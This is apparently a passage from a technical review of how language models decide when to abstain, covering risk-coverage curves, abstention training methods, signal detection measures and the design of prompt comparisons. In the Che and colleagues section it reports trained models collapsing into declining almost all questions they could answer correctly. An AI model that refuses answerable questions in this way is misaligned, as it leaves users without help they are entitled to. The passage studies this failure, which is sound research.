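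With retrieved documents in the prompt, TruthRL cut the share of all questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly from 43.5% to 19.4% on the factual question set CRAG. Coverage fell from 92% to 76% and risk from 47% to 26%. The share of all questions that the model answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Withholding answers can't raise this share, so at least part of the improvement came from better answers, although Wei and colleagues attribute it to the model recognising better what it doesn't know.

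Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed UCPO in response to problems that a fixed reward for abstaining can cause. They tested such a reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for expressing uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B got few mathematics problems right and, when the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or more, ended up abstaining on nearly all of them. Qwen3-8B got most of the problems right and hardly ever abstained.

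UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other and sets the incentive to abstain separately. If a, w and u are the shares of a group that are right, wrong and uncertain, the incentive is the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − u) × w/(u + w) − u × a/(a + w)

If a group of eight has two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, γ is 0.69, so training strongly encourages abstaining. With five right, one wrong and two abstentions, γ is only 0.04.

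### What training to abstain adds

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of three sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered without access to documents. To match coverage, they counted the answers each trained model gave and kept the same number of the starting model's most confident answers.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at 72.7% coverage. The risks for token probability and P(True) follow from the formula.

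| Method | G_ans | G_dis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token probability | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |

TruthRL seems to have become much better at choosing what to withhold when it is compared with token probability. It has no such advantage over semantic entropy, and its 5.9-point lead over that method comes entirely from better answers.

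The averages over the nine combinations of model and question set follow the same pattern. G_dis averaged 59.5% with token probability, 74.8% with P(True), 84.6% with semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. Semantic entropy and TruthRL differed by at most 1.4 points in each of the nine combinations. G_ans for TruthRL averaged 5.07% and ranged from 1.2% to 9.1%.

The published risks imply an average r₀ of about 55%, so the 59.5% for token probability is barely better than chance. This may be because the models reasoned before answering and the score covered only the final answer's tokens, which the reasoning had already largely determined. An experimenter who used only this score would conclude that TruthRL had taught the model to recognise its errors, even though a better score could already detect errors in the starting model.

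If the remaining advantage comes from better answers, training for accuracy alone should produce it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewarding the starting models only for right answers and then applying a threshold. The next table gives the mean risk over the nine combinations. Both threshold columns use a probe as the confidence score.

| Coverage matched to | Model trained to abstain | Threshold on starting model | Threshold after accuracy training |
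|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than that baseline, but slightly worse than a threshold on a model trained for accuracy. Averaged over three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, accuracy training with a probe had 5.05 points lower risk than TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, but 0.30 points higher risk on the other two models. Because the difference depends on the model, it is fairer to call the two approaches tied than to say that accuracy training is better.

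Training for accuracy lowered the risk of thresholding in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, by 3.55 points on average. These comparisons are far from independent because they come from 18 pairs of curves, each read at five coverages, three of which usually lie close together. The 81 reductions therefore count as fewer than 81 independent repetitions of the experiment.

The average also hides curves that cross. These are the risks for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions:

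| Coverage | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| 33% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| 51% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 47.1% | 38.6% |

When semantic entropy was used to rank the answers, accuracy training nearly doubled the risk at 15% coverage and lowered it at 51%. When a probe refitted to the trained model was used instead, training lowered the risk at all three coverage levels. The model had become better at answering, but agreement among its samples had become worse at identifying its most reliable answers. Across all models, question sets and scores, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell in 28 of 36 cases. The ranking of answers often got worse in these cases too, but the improvement in the answers outweighed this.

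The models have only seven or eight billion parameters and the questions have short answers, so the results may not carry over to larger models, long replies or tasks with many steps. Zhang and colleagues also excluded every question on which any compared method produced an invalid output, such as endless repetition or a missing final answer. They did so partly because an invalid output has no meaningful confidence score. Most of these failures came from the starting models, so counting them as errors would have made accuracy training look better. But the reported risks cover only the questions on which every method produced a valid output, and a deployed model will also receive the other questions.

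### Why the abstention reward controls coverage poorly

A developer might try to set a model's coverage by adjusting the reward for abstaining, now written γ. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, then under the payoff rule a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (1 + γ)/2. This threshold is 5% when γ is −0.9, 25% at −0.5, 50% at 0 and 75% at +0.5, so coverage should fall steadily as γ rises.

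Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained Qwen2.5-7B with several values of γ and found that raising it above −0.9 had little effect on coverage. At −1, abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer and the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and then changed little. On TriviaQA, it was 73.9% at −0.5 and 72.7% at both 0 and +0.5. Among the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage changed most for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, where it rose from 38% to 46% as abstaining became more rewarding.

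The arithmetic of the training method suggests a reason. It divides each reply's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of four wrong answers and one abstention:

- When γ = −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The abstention's advantage is 0.08/0.04 = 2.
- When γ = 0, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The advantage is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

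A tiny bonus for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a large one, except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. This would explain the abrupt drop between −1 and −0.9. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues normalised rewards in the same way, and their coverage on CRAG fell from 85% to 76% to 66% as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5. Their model had retrieved documents and different questions, so the lack of control that Zhang and colleagues found may not be general.

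Under some conditions, coverage can collapse altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed training with +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let p be the probability that the model chooses to answer a question, and q its chance of being right if it does. The training signal that pushes it towards or away from answering is proportional to

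p(1 − p) × (q − λ(1 − q))

The second factor is the expected score from answering. If it is positive, training should make the model answer more often. But p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero, because a model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback on whether its answers would be right. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull it back. Che and colleagues showed that this pull contains the same factor p(1 − p), so it also weakens as the model nearly stops answering.

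For this to happen, answering every question must lose points on average. The model must also use shared internal features to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, so that penalties on the hard ones make it avoid the easy ones too. Che and colleagues created these conditions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard training questions kept the median at 1.000.

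A single run with a 7B model also collapsed by the tenth step and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. So a collapsed run can recover, but much later than most developers would wait.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues made the model's first token a choice between answering and refusing, and did not test refusals in free text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B got about 80% of the PopQA questions wrong before training, so answering every question would have lost points under TruthRL's scoring. Yet the trained model answered about 20% of them. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's original training data may not have met their conditions, because a model gets more answers right when it has retrieved documents.

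Their remedy resembles training for accuracy and applying a threshold afterwards. During training, the model answers every question and a separate output estimates its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for the squared error of this estimate. The model withholds answers only at deployment, when a threshold is applied to the confidence estimate. In the 1.5B model, this method raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage from 47% to about 80%.

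### Training for the area under the curve

A developer can also train the model to rank its answers without fixing coverage in advance. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models state a confidence with each answer and ranked a batch of 1,536 answers by that confidence. Each answer's rank determined its weight, which the model gained if the answer was right and lost if it was wrong. Errors have the same weights in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). In a batch of ten, the most confident answer would have a weight of 2.93 and the least confident 0.1, so a model loses most when it is confident and wrong.

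They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. For comparison, they trained it for accuracy alone, and for accuracy plus calibration of the stated confidence. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) on test questions of the same type. For the last column, they replaced stated confidence with agreement among samples, both in testing and in the two kinds of training that use a confidence score.

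| Training reward | AURC with stated confidence | AURC with agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Area under the curve | 0.44 | 0.35 |

On six other question sets, the areas with stated confidence were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.41, in the same order. The area was 0.44 before any training, so training for accuracy or calibration on one kind of question made the ranking of answers to other kinds slightly worse overall.

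The gain from training on the curve came mostly from better ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence. At full coverage, the three models had similar error rates. Luo and colleagues also compared the models on just the questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, which removes differences in accuracy. The model trained on the curve stated an average confidence of 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. The model trained for accuracy stated 1.00 and 0.98, which are too close together to be useful for setting a threshold.

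The last column of the table largely reconciles these results with Zhang and colleagues' finding that training to abstain brought little improvement in distinguishing ability. When the score is agreement among samples instead of stated confidence, the model trained only for accuracy improves from 0.56 to 0.37, close to the 0.35 of the model trained on the curve. The accuracy-trained model could already rank its answers fairly well, but its stated confidence didn't reflect this. Training on the curve made stated confidence much more informative, which is useful because stated confidence requires one answer per question instead of eight.

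A model with a better curve can still answer few questions when the accuracy target is demanding. Luo and colleagues took the models trained on the multi-paragraph questions and tested them on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with a target of 75% accuracy. The model trained for accuracy could not reach the target at any threshold. The model trained to improve the curve reached 78.9%, but answered only 3.0% of the questions.

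### From training to prompts

These experiments suggest that the starting weights already contain much of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy extracted it from models not trained to abstain, and matched TruthRL. Training had its largest effects on answer quality and on how much of this information appeared in the model's own decisions or stated confidence. Training could also change coverage drastically without much change in the model's knowledge, as the collapse in Che and colleagues' experiments shows.

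These results don't settle whether the weights alone determine the frontier, because training changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt. TruthRL and UCPO ran under a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, while the threshold methods ran under a prompt that only asked for an answer. Some of the 5.07% they credit to better answering could come from the different prompt. Running the starting model under both prompts would show how much.

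Zeng and colleagues tested an uncertainty prompt without training. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of given answers that were right from 19.1% to 21.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75.5% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B. They did not compare results at equal coverage, so we can't tell from these figures whether the prompt improved the answers, improved the choice of what to withhold, or only made the models answer less.

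The formula can separate these effects. An evaluator first has the model answer every question under the old prompt to get r₀, then runs the new prompt and counts how many answers it corrects, breaks and withholds. The evaluator compares the result with a threshold on the old answers that gives the same coverage. It helps to report corrected and broken answers separately. Correcting 14 and breaking 11 gives the same G_ans as correcting 4 and breaking 1, but suggests that the new wording mostly reshuffled the answers.

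G_dis has a weakness here, because it scores each withheld answer by what the model said under the old prompt. In the worked example, 24 of the 30 withheld answers had been wrong. Suppose the experimenter now forces the model to answer those 30 questions under the new prompt, and it gets 5 of the 24 right and still gets the other 6 right. Then only 19 of the 30 withheld answers would have been wrong, which is 63% instead of 80%.

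If the model answered everything under the new prompt, it would make 13 + 19 = 32 errors, so its accuracy has risen from 60% to 68%. It still makes 13 errors in the 70 answers it gives. Under the original formula, the new prompt slightly improves answering and leaves the model's distinguishing ability at 80%. The forced answers show a larger improvement in answering, partly cancelled by a poorer choice of what to withhold.

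The same could be true of TruthRL. A model trained with it gives no answer when it abstains, and Zhang and colleagues scored its abstentions against the starting model's answers. To find out, an experimenter would need forced answers from the trained model as well.

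## Sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory

Once a model has been forced to answer the questions it declined, its answers can be sorted into four groups by whether they are right or wrong and whether the model originally gave or withheld them. Signal detection theory deals with choices like whether to answer or withhold. A radar operator who reports an aircraft after a faint echo may be mistaken, while one who waits for a clear echo may miss an aircraft. If two operators report different numbers of aircraft, one may be better at telling echoes from noise (a difference in sensitivity) or may only be more willing to report (a difference in criterion).

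### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

For abstention, the signal to detect is a right answer. The hit rate, h, is the share of the model's right answers that it gives rather than withholds, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the same share for its wrong answers. In the opening example, 60 of the 100 answers were right. If the new instruction leaves the answers unchanged, the model gives 40 of the 60 right ones and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so h is 66.7% and f is 25%.

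Lowering the threshold on a confidence score lets through more right answers and more wrong ones, so h and f rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots h against f as the threshold moves. Random withholding gives a diagonal line, because it lets through equal shares of right and wrong answers. A better ranking bends the curve towards the corner where h is 100% and f is zero.

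The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten ranked answers in the earlier table include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so the area is 20/24, or 0.833. A random ranking would average 0.5.

### How d' and c work

The simplest version of the theory assumes that each answer comes with some amount of evidence that it is right. For right answers, this evidence follows a bell curve. For wrong answers, it follows another bell curve of the same width, centred lower down. The model gives every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in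 *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

d' = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. If 84% of right answers pass the threshold, the threshold lies about one standard deviation below their centre, so z(84%) is about 1. z(50%) is 0, and z(16%) is about −1. In the opening example, z(66.7%) = 0.43 and z(25%) = −0.67, so d' is about 1.1 and c is 0.12.

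A d' of zero means the evidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. With a d' of 1.5, a right answer outranks a wrong one in about 86% of pairs. A positive c means the threshold is stricter than neutral, and a negative c means it is laxer.

Comparing c between question sets is risky. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion computed from right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. If harder questions lower the model's confidence in all its answers, c rises even though the confidence threshold for answering hasn't changed.

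### Converting between the two curves

Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers everything. Then

coverage = a × h + (1 − a) × f

risk = (1 − a) × f / coverage

For the opening example, coverage is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, and risk is 0.1/0.5 = 20%. The conversion also works backwards, with h = coverage × (1 − risk)/a and f = coverage × risk/(1 − a). Risk at full coverage is 1 − a, so a complete risk-coverage curve includes accuracy and everything else needed to draw the ROC curve. The ROC curve alone isn't enough to calculate risk, because it doesn't include accuracy.

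Dividing the share of given answers that are right by the share that are wrong gives

(1 − risk)/risk = a/(1 − a) × h/f

The odds that an answer the model gives is right equal the odds before any selection multiplied by h/f. A prompt can therefore lower risk by raising accuracy, even if it doesn't change the ROC curve. The table shows this for a d' of 1.5.

| Accuracy | c | h | f | Coverage | Risk | h − f |
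|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 1 | 40.1% | 4.0% | 22.1% | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 60.9% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 65.6% | 13.6% | 50.0% | 8.2% | 0.52 |

Raising accuracy can shift the risk-coverage curve substantially even when sensitivity stays the same. With a neutral threshold, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% cuts risk from 22.7% to 11.2% and increases coverage. If coverage is instead held at 50%, the same rise in accuracy cuts risk to 8.2%.

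Real models show the same effect. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had open models with seven to nine billion parameters answer 5,000 trivia questions and ranked the answers by average token log-probability. The table compares the measured risk at 50% coverage with the risk that the formulas predict from accuracy and ROC area alone, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Accuracy | ROC area | Measured risk | Predicted risk |
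|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.847 | 26.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The predictions are within 0.3 percentage points. Gemma was the worst at ranking its answers, but its risk was lower than base Llama's because more of its answers were correct to begin with.

Sensitivity can even fall while the risk-coverage curve improves. Suppose a new prompt corrects the ninth of the ten ranked answers and changes nothing else. Risk falls at 90% and 100% coverage and stays the same everywhere else. But a right answer now ranks below two wrong ones, so the ROC area drops from 0.833 to 15/21, or 0.714. Prompts that fix answers the model was unsure about will tend to have this effect. A lower d' under a new prompt therefore doesn't show that the prompt did harm.

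### Why Youden's J can mislead

Youden's J is h − f, the last column of the table above. Zong and colleagues compute this difference, which reaches 1 only if the model gives every right answer and withholds every wrong one.

J depends on both sensitivity and the threshold. With d' fixed at 1.5, J is 0.55 at the neutral threshold and 0.36 when c is 1. An over-cautious model that moved from the stricter threshold to the neutral one would raise its J by half while staying on the same curve. J can also stay the same despite a real shift, since the first and third rows of the table have equal J but very different risks.

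Two models can have a similar J while making opposite mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on When2Call, a test of whether a model uses a software tool when it should. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so their J values are about 0.30 and 0.28. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

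A rise in J proves that the ROC curve has moved if the new value exceeds the maximum J on the old curve. With equal variances and a d' of 1.5, that maximum is 0.55. An experimenter needs the whole old curve to apply this test.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics called AA-Omniscience. One of its published measures is the "hallucination rate". Among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of abstaining. In the notation used here,

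hallucination rate = (1 − a) × f / (1 − a × h)

The denominator includes right answers that the model withheld, so the rate equals the false-alarm rate only if the model withholds no right answers.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An October article by the same firm, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The gap shows that Astra guesses far more readily when it fails to produce a right answer. It doesn't show that Argon is better at recognising its errors, because one model could produce both figures. Take an invented model with 60% accuracy and a d' of 1.5:

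| c | Coverage | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | 83% | 30% | 59% |
| 0.73 | 33% | 8% | 4% |

The rate alone doesn't determine coverage or risk either. A model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's results page, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

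Publishing accuracy next to the rate helps because together they give one operating point. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly. A stricter threshold would normally lower it, because the model would withhold some right answers. So the newer model probably knows more or chooses better what to withhold, but one operating point per model can't show which.

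### Equal variances

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. To check this, researchers plot z(h) against z(f) at many thresholds. Equal variation gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more among right answers.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted these lines to 168,000 answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Cacioli suggests that the models' knowledge is strong for some right answers and weak for others, while their wrong answers cluster in between.

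The results of Cacioli's later study are less uniform. The slope was 0.78 for Mistral-7B and 0.91 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but 1.01 for Gemma and 1.18 for the base version of Llama. That base version had a slope of 0.78 in the earlier study. Cacioli had corrected a grading fault by then, but this can't explain the change, because the later analysis gives nearly the same slopes with the old grades. The reason may be that the earlier study sorted confidence scores into 20 bins of equal width, while the later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers.

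The slope affects any d' computed from one operating point per prompt. On Cacioli's fitted line for Mistral, the formula gives a d' of 1.01 where half the wrong answers pass the threshold and 1.37 where only 5% do. For the base version of Llama, it gives 1.61 and 1.31 at the same two rates. An instruction that only made both models stricter would therefore seem to increase Mistral's sensitivity and reduce Llama's. The ROC area avoids this problem because it doesn't assume bell curves, but computing it requires a score for every answer.

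Grading errors can also distort measured sensitivity. The original grader often marked right answers wrong when they appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. Correcting the grades lowered Mistral's ROC area from 0.855, the highest of the four models, to 0.792, the third highest. A prompt that made replies longer could produce an apparent change in sensitivity in the same way.

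### One dimension of evidence

The theory also assumes that the model compares a single quantity with a single threshold. Suppose half the questions are about medicine, and the model is equally accurate in both halves. In each half it gives 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so its d' is 1.68. A new prompt then makes it decline every medical question. Across all questions, h falls to 40% and f to 10%, so d' drops to 1.03. The model's risk is unchanged, and it chooses which non-medical questions to answer exactly as well as before. d' drops because the model now applies different thresholds to the two halves, which the formula doesn't distinguish from a loss of sensitivity.

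The score may combine correctness with other things. In the earlier study, Cacioli measured the probability that models gave to the reference answer and to their own wrong answers. The models' own mistakes were generally at least as probable as the reference answers, so sensitivity was about zero in most cases. Sensitivity was 1.7 to 3.4 when the reference answers were compared with randomly chosen wrong answers. Token probability reflects how natural a phrase is to the model as well as whether it is right, and a model's own mistakes are natural to it.

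### Does sensitivity stay constant when bias changes?

Psychologists can change a person's criterion by paying more for hits or charging more for false alarms. The theory predicts that d' will stay the same, because the person still sees the same stimulus. With a language model, a new setting or instruction can change the answer that the model has to judge.

Cacioli tested whether temperature changes only the criterion and found that it did not. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved, but the ROC area also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and accuracy fell. For the base version of Llama on trivia questions, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6% while the ROC area rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Under the equal-variance formulas, these changes would raise risk at 30% coverage from about 17% to 28%, despite the higher sensitivity. In the later study, which used corrected grades and a different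 measure, temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0 changed how informative confidence was for this model but hardly at all for the other three.

Cacioli also tried system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A prompt that called for caution made Llama-3-8B-Instruct decline 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%. The estimated criterion changed by at most 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. This was an exploratory test with the faulty grader, so it is only weak evidence that cautious prompts lower sensitivity, but it suggests that experimenters can't assume such a prompt moves only the criterion.

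*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is a larger test of constancy. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, both before and after the training that turns the models into assistants. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A higher stated percentage should make a model more likely to answer "AI" without making it better at telling the texts apart.

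Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by an average of 1.19, while d' moved by an average of 0.14 and in no consistent direction. The change in d' was statistically reliable in 28 of 72 comparisons; chance alone would produce about four. In all but 14 comparisons, though, the model gave almost every text the same answer at one share or the other. In those 14, the criterion moved reliably every time and d' only three times.

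d' therefore stayed approximately constant. If the same change occurred in abstention, with d' rising from 1.5 to 1.64, risk would fall from 22.7% to 20.6% at 50% accuracy and 50% coverage. An instruction meant only to change caution could then shift risk by about two percentage points as a side effect. The comparison is loose, because judging who wrote a text is a different task from judging one's own answers, and many of the models were close to chance at judging authorship.

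Adding labelled examples to the prompt did change sensitivity. When Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled texts before the one to be judged, d' rose reliably in 12 of 17 combinations of model and text type. The examples show which features go with which author, whereas the overall share of AI texts gives no information about any particular text.

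## How to design a test that can detect a shift

Measuring a whole curve under each prompt is necessary because two operating points can't show whether the curve has shifted. If a model answers less and errs less under a new prompt, as in the opening example, it may have only moved along its old curve, or its new curve may be better or worse. Measuring whole curves also avoids the equal-variance assumption behind d'.

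### The protocol

1. Fix the questions and the grading rules in advance. Use questions with known answers, test unanswerable ones separately, and reserve some questions for choosing prompts and fitting probes.
2. Write several wordings of each prompt.
3. Run every question under every wording and record whether the model answers or abstains.
4. After each abstention, ask for a best guess (the forced answer).
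5. Collect at least two confidence scores for every answer, including the forced ones.
6. Draw a curve for each prompt and score, and mark the model's own operating point on the plot.
7. Compare the prompts' risks at coverages chosen in advance.
8. Compare accuracy at full coverage and the quality of the ranking, and use the decomposition formula to divide any difference in risk between them.

The test needs several prompt wordings because small differences in a prompt can affect accuracy. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the prompt required a structured record containing the answer and a stated confidence, 76.4% of the answers were right, compared with 82.4% when it required only a letter. If a cautious prompt and a neutral one also differ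 in format, the format could cause the whole shift.

If a test compares two confidence scores, both must apply to the same answers. Ortiz took stated confidence from one prompt and token probability from another, so the two curves differ in their answers as well as their scores. Ortiz therefore did not compare accuracy between them and looked only at how each score changed when the model saw fewer video frames.

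The experimenter also has to grade the answers again under each prompt, because an intervention can change what the model can answer. Yang and colleagues did this after training their models to judge their own ability. Performance on mathematics problems fell, on average, to about a third of its original level in models trained to output only the decision. Comparing these models' decisions with their abilities before training would have given the wrong result.

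It also helps to run the unchanged prompt twice. Zhang and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token, yet repeated runs of the same prompt still produced slightly different answers. In two cases, this created an apparent gain in answering ability of about 0.3%. A prompt's effect should be clearly larger than such differences.

### What a forced answer may distort

Without forced answers, the curve ends at the model's own coverage. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit when they added a probe to a model trained with TruthRL. The probe could remove some of the model's answers, but it had nothing to rank where the model abstained.

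A forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given without the option to abstain. In Zong and colleagues' procedure, the model guesses after writing "I don't know". The second request may give it more time to reason, which could improve the answer. The model may also state a lower confidence to be consistent with its abstention.

That second effect could make the test circular. Under the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 for forced answers and mostly between 0.8 and 1 for the right answers it gave at once. The low figures may reflect real doubt, but if abstaining itself lowered them, the withheld answers would rank at the bottom because the model had withheld them. Selecting the same number of answers by stated confidence would then reproduce the model's own choices, and its operating point would fall on the frontier however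 badly it had chosen.

One remedy is to compute P(True) in a new conversation that contains only the question and the proposed answer. Another is to collect a second set of answers without the option to abstain in the prompt. Suppose 20% of the forced answers are right, but 30% of the answers to the same questions are right when the prompt never offers that option. The forced answers may then understate how many correct answers the model withheld. Neither set perfectly records what the model would have said, since removing the option also changes the prompt, but a conclusion that holds for both is much safer.

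### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the true risks at 50% coverage are 20% under one prompt and 17% under the other. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers needed per prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here,

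n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.141) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,600

At 50% coverage, 2,600 answers require 5,200 questions per prompt. This assumes each prompt gets its own independent sample of questions. It also treats the confidence cut-off as known, so a real test needs somewhat more questions.

Using the same questions for both prompts reduces the number considerably. A question that produces a wrong answer under both prompts, or under neither, doesn't affect the difference. At 50% coverage, risks of 20% and 17% mean that the model answers 10% and 8.5% of all questions wrongly. Suppose it answers 6.5% wrongly under both prompts, 3.5% only under the first and 2% only under the second. The prompts then differ on 5.5% of the questions, and the number needed is about

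7.85 × 0.055 / 0.015² ≈ 1,900

If they differed on 10%, the number would be about 3,500. A small pilot can estimate this share.

The experimenter can get an interval for the difference with a paired bootstrap. Each repetition draws questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's results under both prompts together, resets each cut-off to match coverage and recalculates the difference. The spread of the differences over thousands of repetitions gives the interval. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 repetitions to compare methods for Qwen3-14B. It resampled the three training runs along with the questions, so that the intervals also reflected differences between runs. A test of prompts should resample wordings in the same way, but with only three wordings, the interval will be a poor guide to wordings in general.

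Risk estimates become unreliable at low coverage. With 5,200 questions and a true risk of 20%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points at 50% coverage but 2.5 points at 5% coverage. At the stricter of Terven and colleagues' two main thresholds, one method gave two answers on TriviaQA, both right, and one on NQ-Open, which was wrong, so its measured risks were 0% and 100%. Ortiz leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 answers, but that cutoff still allows imprecise estimates. One error in 52 answers is a risk of 1.9%, with a 95% interval that extends to about 10%.

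Because curves can cross, a test at one coverage may miss a shift or make the worse curve look better. The test should instead use several coverages chosen before seeing the results, such as 20%, 50% and 80%. Each extra comparison raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so the intervals have to be wider. Terven and colleagues planned five comparisons and used 99% intervals, which keeps the chance of any spurious finding to about 5%.

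Choosing the best of many prompts creates a similar problem. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true risk of 20% at 50% coverage, and the experimenter tests each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The lowest measured risk will average about 16.7%. Using the same questions for all 20 prompts reduces this effect, because their errors overlap, but doesn't remove it. The experimenter should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its advantage on another. An envelope should also be chosen and measured on separate sets, because otherwise it would combine the luckiest result at each coverage.

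### Which measure to report

*On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) criticises area measures for mixing answer quality with ranking quality. It compares two hypothetical systems that each give ten answers. System A gets six right and ranks four of them at the top. System B gets nine right but gives its only wrong answer the third-highest confidence. Their areas under the precision-recall curve, which also plots quality against quantity, are nearly identical at 0.863 and 0.865. A random ranking would average about 0.64 for A and 0.91 for B, so A's ranking is better than chance and B's is worse.

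The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can be even more misleading. These are the values for the same two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| AURC | 0.218 | 0.143 |
| AURC expected from a random ranking | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Excess AURC | 0.106 | 0.133 |
| Excess AURC expected from a random ranking | 0.287 | 0.090 |
| ROC area | 0.708 | 0.222 |

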